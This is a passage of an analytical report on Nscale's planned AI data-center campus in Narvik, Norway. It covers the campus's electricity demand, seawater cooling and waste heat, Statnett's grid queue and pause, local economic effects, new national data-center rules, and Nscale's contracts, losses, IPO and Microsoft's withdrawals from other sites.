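230 MW × 8,760 hours = 2,014,800 MWh, or about 2.0 terawatt-hours (TWh)

Norway's data centers used 2.5 TWh in 2024, according to the Norwegian Government's *A data centre industry for a greener future*, which also cites an NVE forecast of 6.0 TWh for 2030. The Narvik campus could account for a third of the 2030 figure. Its 230 MW equals 0.9 percent of Norway's peak demand of just over 25,000 MW. Its share of demand in the northern price area will be several times larger, because most Norwegians live further south.

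Actual use will be lower than the reservation, because Nscale must stay below the reservation even on the hottest day with every GPU busy. At other times, some GPUs will be idle or under repair, and cooling takes less power in cold weather. In *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*, Teige (2026) assumes 70 percent average use for Norwegian data centers in general. At that rate, Narvik would consume 1.4 TWh a year.

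The Narvik campus may well run above 70 percent of capacity, since Microsoft is short of computing and has good reason to keep the GPUs it rents busy. The campus will still use far less than 2.0 TWh of electricity in 2027 because Nscale will be installing the chips in stages.

### Seawater cooling and waste heat

OpenAI's July 2025 announcement described closed-loop, direct-to-chip liquid cooling, in which circulating liquid carries heat away from the chips. Large fans can then release the heat into the air, with refrigeration added when the air is too warm. Northern Norway's climate makes this easier than in most places, but the fans and pumps still need power.

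Nscale wants to cool the campus with seawater from the fjord instead. Pumps would bring cold seawater to a heat exchanger, where it would absorb heat from the liquid that cools the chips without mixing with it. In July 2026 Nscale presented a sketch by the engineering firm Norconsult that places the heat exchanger, a pump station and a heated seawater pool beside the small-boat harbor in Bjerkvik. According to *Nscale vil kjøle ned datasenteret i Narvik med sjøvann* (Seglsten, 2026), Nscale believes the system could cut electricity use considerably, but local politicians have yet to approve it.

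The saving could be worth more as computing capacity than as a lower electricity bill. At the ratio in Aaktik Digital's application, 230 MW from the grid supports about 177 MW of computers, with the rest going to the 30 percent overhead. If seawater cooling halved that overhead, the same connection would support 200 MW of computers. The additional 23 MW would run more than 7,000 Rubin GPUs, at the power per GPU that Nscale plans for West Virginia.

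Nscale may need that room. Judging by Nscale's other sites, Microsoft's two orders should take 204 to 214 MW. If the power figures from those sites include cooling, the orders fit within the reservation. If they cover only the computers, cooling and everything else would have to run on the remaining 16 to 26 MW, a much smaller share than Aaktik Digital's application allows for.

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. At full power, Narvik would give off about 2.0 TWh of heat a year, as much energy as 125,000 homes use at 16,000 kWh each. OpenAI said in 2025 that "low-carbon enterprises in the region" would be able to use the heat, but it did not name any. The swimming pool at Bjerkvik would use very little of it.

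The campus's waste heat is hard to reuse, mainly because water from a cooling system is cooler than the water in most district heating networks and is expensive to pipe far. A fish farm or greenhouse next to the campus would be a better customer, but someone would have to build one. In September, Nscale had still not given NVE its analysis of such options.

### The queue for a grid connection

A company that wants a large amount of power in Norway asks its grid company for capacity. If the project is far enough along and the grid has room, Statnett reserves the capacity. Otherwise the project waits in a queue. Tveitdal (2026), in *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*, gives Statnett's figures for data centers in November 2026:

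| Stage | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Connected | 800 MW |
| Reserved | 4,200 MW |
| In the queue | 9,100 MW |
| Informal enquiries | 18,000 MW |

Together these exceed Norway's peak electricity demand. Developers will build far less than that. Joining the queue is free, and "there is a lot of air" in it, according to Reynir Jóhannesson, head of the trade association Norsk Datasenterindustri, quoted in Valle (2026), *Datasenterindustrien om strømkøen*. Teige reports that the consultancy DNV expects developers to complete, within ten years, about 12 percent of the projects that have asked for grid access.

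Nscale is among the companies asking for much more power than they have. It has applied for 1 gigawatt in Helgeland, in the southern part of Nordland county, and for 140 MW at Ballangsleira, a second site in Narvik municipality, according to Fenstad. The Helgeland request is for more power than all the data centers connected in Norway today combined. That project, at Korgen, has grown quickly. In October 2025, High North News' *Aker Nscale Planning Another AI Data Center in Northern Norway* reported that it could be as extensive as the one in Narvik.

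By the following June, Nscale was planning a data center in Helgeland with up to four times Narvik's 230 MW. According to Valle (2026), *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*, other applicants would have to drop out before Nscale could get that much power. On December 2, 2026, Nscale obtained an option to buy a project in Bjerkreim, in southwestern Norway, that is waiting for 360 MW. The option depends on grid access and a final investment decision. None of these three projects adds to the capacity at Kvandal.

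On July 1, 2026, Statnett tightened its criteria to favor developers that are more likely to build (Sævold (2026), in *Statnett vil rydde i strømkøen*). Tore Strandskog, a director at the employers' organization NHO, thinks such criteria and a queue fee could clear the backlog within months, without a licensing system (Strandskog (2026), in *Datasenterkøen kan ryddes allerede nå*).

On November 9, Statnett went further and paused new reservations for data centers until August 1, 2027, at the latest. Its stated reasons were technical. A grid operator must balance supply and demand every second, and software can make thousands of GPUs start or stop work at once. Data centers are also sensitive to disturbances, so several could disconnect together and make a small fault worse. Statnett is writing rules on how fast data centers may change their demand and when they may disconnect, according to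 Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026).

The pause also affects projects that already have a reservation. Data centers whose technical design Statnett has approved can still connect, but Sævold found that only 6 of the 24 reservations due for connection before August 2027 would go ahead as normal. In December 2025 NVE considered grid capacity and safe connection settled for the first 130 MW at Narvik. That is a good sign for Hent's buildings, but Statnett approves technical designs separately. Any part of the campus without that approval could be delayed, regardless of Nscale's construction schedule.

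### Jobs, prices and land

Supporters of the campus see it as a way to use northern power at home. Eirik Frantzen, Nordkraft's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had achieved its goal "to increase consumption locally". Eriksen called the planned data center a "catalyst for industrial development, job creation, and export revenues", according to Datacenter Forum. Jan Jahren, chief executive of Sentia, pointed to jobs, training and orders for suppliers in the Narvik region when its subsidiary Hent won the larger building contract.

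Data centers provide fewer permanent jobs than construction jobs. The research foundation Fafo found that two of the largest data centers for which it had figures each provided between 80 and 220 full-time jobs in operation, including people working for customers and suppliers, Teige reports. The large sites had the fewest jobs per megawatt. If Narvik falls in the same range, it would employ many people for a place the size of Bjerkvik, but few for a project costing many billions of dollars.

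Narvik municipality owns 35.6 percent of Nordkraft, which in October 2025 sold Aker its 20 percent stakes in the two companies that held the site. Nordkraft's board proposed an extra dividend of 125 million kroner, of which the municipality would receive about 44.5 million.

Municipalities' regular income from data centers is less certain. They can no longer levy property tax on production equipment, such as the GPUs that make up most of the Narvik campus's value. The Socialist Left Party (SV) and the far-left party Rødt want to restore that right. Municipalities can also receive cheap "concession power" as compensation for hydropower development, in amounts that depend partly on local electricity use. In May 2026 the energy ministry excluded data centers from that calculation. Under a political agreement that Teige describes, data centers still count if their developers made the final investment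 decision before May 6. Narvik's first buildings should qualify, but Nscale announced the $790 million loan on May 11, so some later buildings may have missed the deadline.

The main objection is that data centers use power other people need. *Hvem tar kraften* (2025), a report by De Facto, a research group that works for trade unions, warned that Norway's solid power surplus would become a deficit if grid companies kept granting capacity as they had. It singled out data centers and producers of hydrogen and ammonia. Klassekampen's *Over halvparten av Norges kraftoverskudd kan gå til datasentre innen 2027* (October 2026) calculated from Statnett's figures that new data centers could take 60 percent of the surplus by late 2027.

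Menon Economics estimated for the government that growth in data centers could raise power prices by 5 to 11 øre per kilowatt-hour in 2035, depending on the area and the pace of growth. That would add 800 to 1,760 kroner a year to the bill of a home using 16,000 kilowatt-hours. Menon assumed that nobody builds additional power plants in response, so the estimate is probably high. It also covers data centers throughout Norway, and the Narvik campus alone would have a much smaller effect.

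Higher prices would not harm everyone in the north. The municipality owns more than a third of Nordkraft, which could not pay an ordinary dividend in 2025, partly because power was so cheap. If prices rose, residents could pay more for electricity while their municipality received more from Nordkraft. A factory that buys its power on the market would pay more without receiving any dividend.

Other industries also lose access to the same grid capacity. Once Nordkraft had committed the reservation to computing, an ammonia plant or smelter at Narvik would have had to apply for its own, and Statnett has since stopped granting new reservations to large industry in the north. Tor Mikkel Wara of the populist-right Progress Party wants households, defense, emergency services and existing industry to have priority in the queue.

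The effects on land are mostly local. NVE noted that the environmental study for the 2021 zoning plan had found "considerable environmental harm", mainly to registered habitats. The land had no farming value, and the nearby reindeer grazing area is across the E6 highway. NVE judged that cables and transformers would add little damage on a site already cleared for industry. It did not ask for outside comments before licensing them because the effects were limited and the municipality had already approved the site.

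### New national rules

The Norwegian government resisted stricter control of data centers until the fall of 2026. In March the Storting, Norway's parliament, considered an SV proposal for a national licensing system. Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)* lists SV's proposed criteria, including social benefit, use of waste heat, and openness about owners and customers. Such openness could have shown whether OpenAI uses Narvik through Microsoft. The Storting instead asked the government to review the effects of further growth and propose a ban on new data centers for cryptocurrency mining, according to Schjødt's *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament*.

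In June, energy minister Terje Aasland rejected the idea that politicians should decide which industries get power first (Solberg, *Danmark vil sende datasentre bakerst i strømkøen*, 2026). In late August, the digitalization minister still rejected licensing, arguing that it would add bureaucracy and discourage investment (Tu.no, *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge*, 2026).

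One exception is section 3-8 of the Energy Act, which took effect on July 1 and lets the government move electricity users ahead in the queue for reasons of national security. Norway's parliament acknowledged that this could disadvantage others who are waiting. The law firm CMS advises data center operators to allow for that risk in their contracts, because compensation for those passed over will be limited. Nscale's plans in Helgeland and at Ballangsleira are more exposed to the risk than the capacity it already has at Kvandal.

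The government changed course on November 9, the day Statnett announced its pause. It now aims to introduce licensing, according to the digitalization ministry's press release *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge* (2026). The government may also ask developers to help pay for new power production. Ministers planned to present the main principles in the fall of 2027.

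Labor, the Conservatives, the Progress Party, the Center Party and the Christian Democrats, which together hold a majority in the Storting, agreed on December 3 to seek a national plan for data centers and a study of a permit system, which the Center Party says should be ready before Statnett's pause ends. They also want the government to examine a fee for large unused reservations, and a requirement that data centers build or finance new power production or free up power from other users. These measures were still proposals in early December, with a Storting vote provisionally scheduled for December 11.

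Microsoft supports a fee, deposit or bank guarantee that developers lose if they miss agreed deadlines, Teige reports. Microsoft also wants the projects closest to construction to go first, which would favor a site like Narvik. But Microsoft and the Norwegian developer Bulk Infrastructure warn that requiring new power production could in practice stop new data centers, because power plants take a long time to build. Statkraft, the state power company, is more optimistic and argues that long-term purchase contracts can lead to new production. It also thinks data centers that can cut their demand when the grid is under strain could connect sooner.

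Opening before a permit system takes effect may not exempt the Narvik campus from it. The government's November plan covers existing data centers as well as new ones, with transitional rules, and gives priority to those that are "useful to society". Digitalization minister Torgeir Micaelsen said that a data center that keeps health data and tax services running is useful and one that mines cryptocurrency is not, but he admitted that it was hard to draw the line between useful and not useful. Microsoft has told the government that Norwegian health services and power companies use its cloud, but it rents the Narvik GPUs to serve customers across Europe.

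## Nscale's share listing and Microsoft's withdrawals from other sites, August to December 2026

On September 18, 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that it had filed a Form S-1, in which a company gives US regulators its accounts and main contracts before selling shares to the public. Over the next seven weeks, newspapers reported that Microsoft had left Nscale's planned data center in England and turned down extra capacity in Texas. Neither report was about Narvik, but that campus has the same developer and customer.

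### Losses and contracts

Nscale had revenue of $140.6 million and a net loss of $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo. Providing its services cost $189.6 million before depreciation, more than customers paid for them. A young data center company can easily spend more than it earns, because it pays for buildings, power and staff at new sites before it can charge customers.

Nscale updated the figures on November 12, estimating nine-month revenue at $307.5 million and its net loss at $1.69 billion, EconoTimes reported. Nscale's auditor had not reviewed the estimates. Third-quarter revenue was therefore about $167 million, more than in the whole first half. Operations accounted for about half of the nine-month loss, and the rest presumably came from interest and other financing costs.

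On August 31, Nscale's total contract value, all the money its signed contracts could bring in over their full terms, was $103.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). Only $2.6 billion of that was active, as were about 25,000 of 461,000 GPUs.

The active GPUs therefore had an average contract value of $104,000 each, and the ones Nscale had yet to deliver about $231,000. Newer chips, higher rents and longer contracts could all explain the difference.

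Two customers make up most of the total:

| Customer | Maximum payments | Share of total contract value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $44.6 billion | 43% |
| Microsoft | $43.8 billion | 42% |
| All others (calculated) | about $15 billion | 15% |

Nscale had depended even more on Microsoft a few weeks earlier. In August its contracts totaled $51 billion, the figure in the headline of The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*, and Microsoft's $43.8 billion is 86 percent of that.

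### The Anthropic contract

On August 25, Anthropic signed a contract for capacity at Monarch, the West Virginia campus where Microsoft has a letter of intent. The contract is for about 460 MW over six years, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bloomberg* (2026). Microsoft and Google had both turned down the deal, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026).

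The 460 MW would support about 148,000 Rubin GPUs at 3.1 kilowatts each, the ratio in Microsoft's letter of intent. Anthropic would then pay roughly $300,000 per GPU, or $5.70 an hour, compared with the $2.72 an hour Microsoft pays for the older chips in its first Narvik contract. The estimate could be well off if the 460 MW includes cooling or if Anthropic is getting different hardware.

Nscale is a long way from earning this money. Monarch's first 2 gigawatts of power are due in the first half of 2028, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. When Nscale filed the S-1, it had no binding commitments to finance the Anthropic project. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per megawatt for Narvik, 460 MW would cost about $17.5 billion. Anthropic can also cancel part of the agreement if Nscale misses a delivery deadline.

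The Anthropic contract helps Narvik because Nscale no longer relies on Microsoft for nearly all its future income, which should reassure investors. But the contract also burdens the project, because Nscale must now raise a very large sum for West Virginia while it is still buying GPUs for Norway.

### Narvik's share of the Microsoft contracts

Microsoft's $43.8 billion covers orders it signed between September 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes both Narvik agreements. The payments run through December 2033 and exclude optional extensions, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). They depend on Nscale delivering the capacity and keeping the service available.

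That last condition limits the "take-or-pay" commitment at Narvik, because Microsoft owes nothing for GPUs that Nscale hasn't installed. Nscale's customer contracts also set delivery milestones and impose penalties for delays, but it is unclear how large the penalties at Narvik could be or whether Microsoft could cancel there if Nscale delivers late.

The 2033 end date is a little surprising. Microsoft's first Narvik contract lasts five years, and Nscale promised the Rubin GPUs for 2027. If the second contract also lasts five years, it should end in 2032 at the latest. Either one of Microsoft's contracts, at Narvik or elsewhere, lasts more than five years, or Nscale expects to deliver some GPUs as late as 2028.

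Nscale's $51 billion contract total from August also gives a lower estimate for the April order for Narvik than the $6.2 billion calculated from Microsoft's total. Nscale had $38 billion in contracts at the end of 2025, so it added $13 billion before Anthropic signed. If all of that came from the 96,000 Rubin GPUs that Microsoft ordered for Narvik and Sines, the contracts were worth about $135,000 per GPU, and the Narvik order about $4.1 billion. Over five years, that is $3.10 per GPU-hour, compared with $4.70 under the higher estimate.

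The two estimates may disagree because the press figure of $24 billion for Microsoft's 2025 orders was too low, or because Nscale's other contracts changed in value. Including the first contract, Narvik is worth between $10.3 billion and $12.4 billion, roughly a quarter of everything Microsoft may pay Nscale. Once full, the campus should bring in at least $2 billion a year, about three times Nscale's total annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

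Nscale's GPU counts also raise doubts about which chips Microsoft will get in its first batch at Narvik. The Next Web reported that Nscale had nearly 289,000 GPUs active or under contract in August, of which 194,000 were Vera Rubins. That leaves about 95,000 of all other types combined, roughly half the 191,600 GB300s that Microsoft had ordered in 2025.

Unless Nscale counts the chips differently in the two cases, about 97,000 of those GB300s had been replaced by Rubin GPUs or dropped from its orders. Some of these must have been for Texas, because the other three sites accounted for only 87,600 GB300s. Texas accounted for 104,000, so all of them could have been for Texas. The 52,000 GPUs at Narvik may therefore still be GB300s, as Nscale announced in October 2025, but Nscale appears to have changed some of that year's orders without announcing it.

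### Loughton

Loughton, in Essex, was to be Nscale's first British data center, with about 23,000 GPUs for Microsoft. In October 2025 Nscale planned to start service there in early 2027. By March 2026 it expected to open sooner, and Computer Weekly gave the opening date as the fourth quarter of 2026.

Nscale's UK data centre could not get electricity in time. The Next Web reported the problem in July, and the authorities later told Nscale not to expect a supply until the 2030s. On October 18, the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out of the site, according to Dina (2026) in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*.

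The Telegraph did not give Microsoft's reason. The headline of Patrizio (2026), *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, attributes the withdrawal to the wait for power, and it's hard to think of a better explanation. GB300s will be several generations old by the 2030s, and a building that won't have power for at least three years doesn't help a company that is short of computing now.

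The Loughton project belongs to Nscale, although *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in its headline that Microsoft had canceled it. Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton and was looking at other sources of power and other British sites. Its spokesman called the relationship with Microsoft "strong and long-term" and told the Telegraph that the grid problem "has no impact on our other contracts". Microsoft did not comment.

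At the average price in the October 2025 deal, Loughton's GPUs were worth about $2.8 billion. That is 6 percent of Microsoft's orders and less than 3 percent of Nscale's total contract value. That total had risen slightly by November, to $105.8 billion, so Nscale either signed new contracts to make up for Loughton or had never included Loughton in the total.

### The Texas option

Microsoft has ordered about 104,000 GPUs for a 240 MW campus that Nscale is developing in Texas. In early November the Financial Times reported that Microsoft would not use an option on another 700 MW there. A Reuters source confirmed this and said Microsoft had made the decision months before Nscale filed its S-1. The original Texas agreement still stands.

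On November 5, Nscale corrected its October 2025 press release, saying the original had incorrectly described Microsoft as "holding an option on a second phase of 700MW", to start in late 2027.

| | Financial Times and Reuters | Nscale's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Did Microsoft have an option on 700 MW? | Yes | Nscale was wrong to write that it did |
| What did Microsoft do? | Turned it down months before the September filing | No explanation |
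| What happens to the capacity? | Nscale is discussing it with several large customers | The campus could grow to 700 MW, and Nscale plans 1.2 GW in Texas over time |

Both accounts could be partly true. Microsoft may have had a looser arrangement, such as a right to negotiate first, which Nscale called an option and Microsoft later declined. It is harder to believe that there was no arrangement of this kind, because the statement stood for more than a year in a release that also quoted Microsoft's Jon Tinter. Nscale withdrew it only after the newspapers reported Microsoft's decision. By then Nscale was trying to sell shares, and American investors can sue over misleading statements, so Nscale's lawyers had good reason to check old press releases.

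The Financial Times estimated that the option could have been worth tens of billions of dollars to Nscale, which is plausible. At 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, 700 MW would support about 226,000 Rubin GPUs. These would be worth $31 billion to $47 billion at the two estimated prices for Microsoft's 2026 orders.

However, Nscale had not counted that money among its contracts. Its $43.8 billion from Microsoft covers signed orders, and according to Reuters, Microsoft had declined the option well before Nscale published that figure. The news therefore lowered expectations of Nscale's growth but did not reduce its contract total.

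It also didn't stop Nscale from borrowing against the rest of the campus. On August 31, when Microsoft had apparently already made its decision, Nscale (2026) closed a loan of up to $1.85 billion for Texas. The loan received an investment-grade rating, which Nscale could hardly have obtained on its own credit, given its losses. As with the Narvik loan, the rating is probably due to the contract behind it. The loan comes to only about $18,000 for each of the 104,000 GPUs, so Nscale will need much more money there too.

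Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026) reported on November 4 that Øyvind Eriksen, Aker's chief executive, was trying to reassure investors before the listing by calling the lost contract minor. That description is fair for Loughton but poor for the Texas option, which might have doubled Microsoft's business with Nscale.

Eriksen is not a neutral judge. He has been a director of Nscale since October 2025, according to Companies House, the British company register. Aker held 22.68 percent of Nscale in July, according to a US lobbying registration (Clerk of the House of Representatives, 2026). Nscale is Aker's second-largest investment.

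### Glomfjord

Bloomberg reported in October that Nscale's "flagship" site in Norway was six months behind schedule, with only 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW running. This was the older site at Glomfjord, not the Narvik campus. Nscale started out at Glomfjord and is building there for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

EconoTimes attributed the delay to leaks in the cooling system, local regulations and slow construction. NRK had earlier reported a four-month delay, so either the work had slipped further or the two outlets measured the delay from different dates. In March, Computer Weekly had reported that Glomfjord was operational and had 30 MW of capacity. The site was running, but seven months later it still had barely a fifth of that capacity.

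Glomfjord's 30 MW is less than a seventh of what Nscale plans at Narvik. The delay at Glomfjord is, if anything, more worrying because the site is small and Nscale has operated there since 2024.

### The listing

Nscale had been preparing to list for longer than outsiders knew. It sent US regulators a confidential draft filing on February 17, 2026, Rijo reports, three weeks before Aker agreed to exchange its half of the Narvik venture for Nscale shares. This timing makes it much more likely that the companies wanted to simplify Narvik's ownership before the listing.

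News reports about the share sale contain very different sums. Nscale wanted to raise up to $3 billion. The $35 billion in the title of Lee (2026), *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty*, is presumably the company valuation Nscale hoped for, more than twice its $14.6 billion valuation in March. The $51 billion in The Next Web's headline was the value of Nscale's contracts.

Bloomberg first reported that Nscale could list as soon as September, but by mid-October the earliest date had moved to October. Investors had turned against neoclouds by then. Dina noted that CoreWeave's shares had just fallen 25 percent in a week and that Firmus, an Australian company, had dropped its listing for lack of support.

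In its November 12 amendment, Nscale still left the price range and the number of shares blank. Companies usually add these figures a week or two before trading starts. On November 19, Stock Analysis' *Nscale Stock* (2026) described Nscale as a private company that had applied to list its shares and was expected to do so before the end of the year.

A delay would hurt Nscale less than it might have in the summer, because it has already raised more than it was seeking from the listing. On September 25 it announced $3.36 billion of convertible financing, loans that the investors can exchange for shares. It had received $2.36 billion by then and expected the last $1 billion, from Nvidia, in mid-November. Nvidia also sells Nscale chips and guarantees part of Nscale's rent in Texas, so it could lose money on all three if demand for GPUs fell.

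At the end of September Nscale had $3.58 billion in cash and $5.52 billion of debt. The cash would not cover the estimated $9.5 billion cost of Microsoft's two Narvik orders, and Nscale is building other projects too. It had also agreed to buy the software company Anyscale for about $1.65 billion, more than twice the Narvik building loan, though it may pay part of the price in shares.

### Could Microsoft leave Narvik too?

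Microsoft left Loughton because it faced a wait until the 2030s for a grid connection. It is unlikely to leave Narvik for the same reason, since that campus already has a grid reservation and a finished substation. Statnett's new technical rules could still delay some of the later buildings while engineers revise the designs, but by months rather than years.

Microsoft declined to buy more capacity in Texas, whereas at Narvik it has already signed for 82,000 GPUs and would have to break a contract, or find a way out of it, to reduce that number. But the Texas decision suggests that growth at Narvik beyond those orders is uncertain. Nobody has agreed to buy the further 290 MW that Nscale and Aker hoped to add there, and Microsoft's existing contracts don't oblige it to extend when they expire.

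Glomfjord is the most relevant precedent, since all three of its problems could recur at Narvik. Narvik will also use liquid cooling, with far more pipes and connections that can leak. Nscale still lacks local approval for its seawater cooling plant, and the regulator has already warned it over waste heat. Most of the buildings aren't due until 2027. Nscale's partners Nordkraft and Hent have more experience with heavy infrastructure, but Nscale has not yet shown that it can deliver a site this size on time.

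Nscale could deliver late and still keep Microsoft as a customer. According to Nscale, Microsoft has already accepted one delay at Narvik. Microsoft's first contract fixed the rent before market prices rose, so if it canceled, it would have to pay more to replace those GPUs. Even if Narvik opened six months late, Microsoft would still be getting a good price. But if rents dropped sharply before Nscale delivered, Microsoft would benefit from any clause that let it out of the contract.

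Running out of money is probably a greater danger to the campus than losing Microsoft. Nscale has to buy tens of thousands of GPUs before Microsoft pays the full rent on them. Lenders have financed such purchases when the customer was strong, as with the Texas loan, and the Narvik contracts should also qualify. But if Nscale's losses or delays elsewhere deter lenders, it could finish the buildings at Narvik and have too few GPUs to fill them.

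Microsoft has announced no change to its Narvik orders. Nscale said that Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton would not affect them, but Nscale had shares to sell and so had a reason to reassure investors. Microsoft's actions are better evidence. It placed its second Narvik order in the same year that it turned down the Texas site and left Loughton, which looks more like choosing among Nscale's sites than abandoning the company.

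If Microsoft did leave, Nscale could probably find another tenant while GPUs remain scarce, as it is trying to do for the spare capacity in Texas. A tenant with weaker credit would be a problem for the banks behind the $790 million loan. OpenAI would also be affected, because it now expects to get its Norwegian computing through Microsoft. To use Narvik, it would have to negotiate the contract that it and Nscale failed to conclude in 2026.
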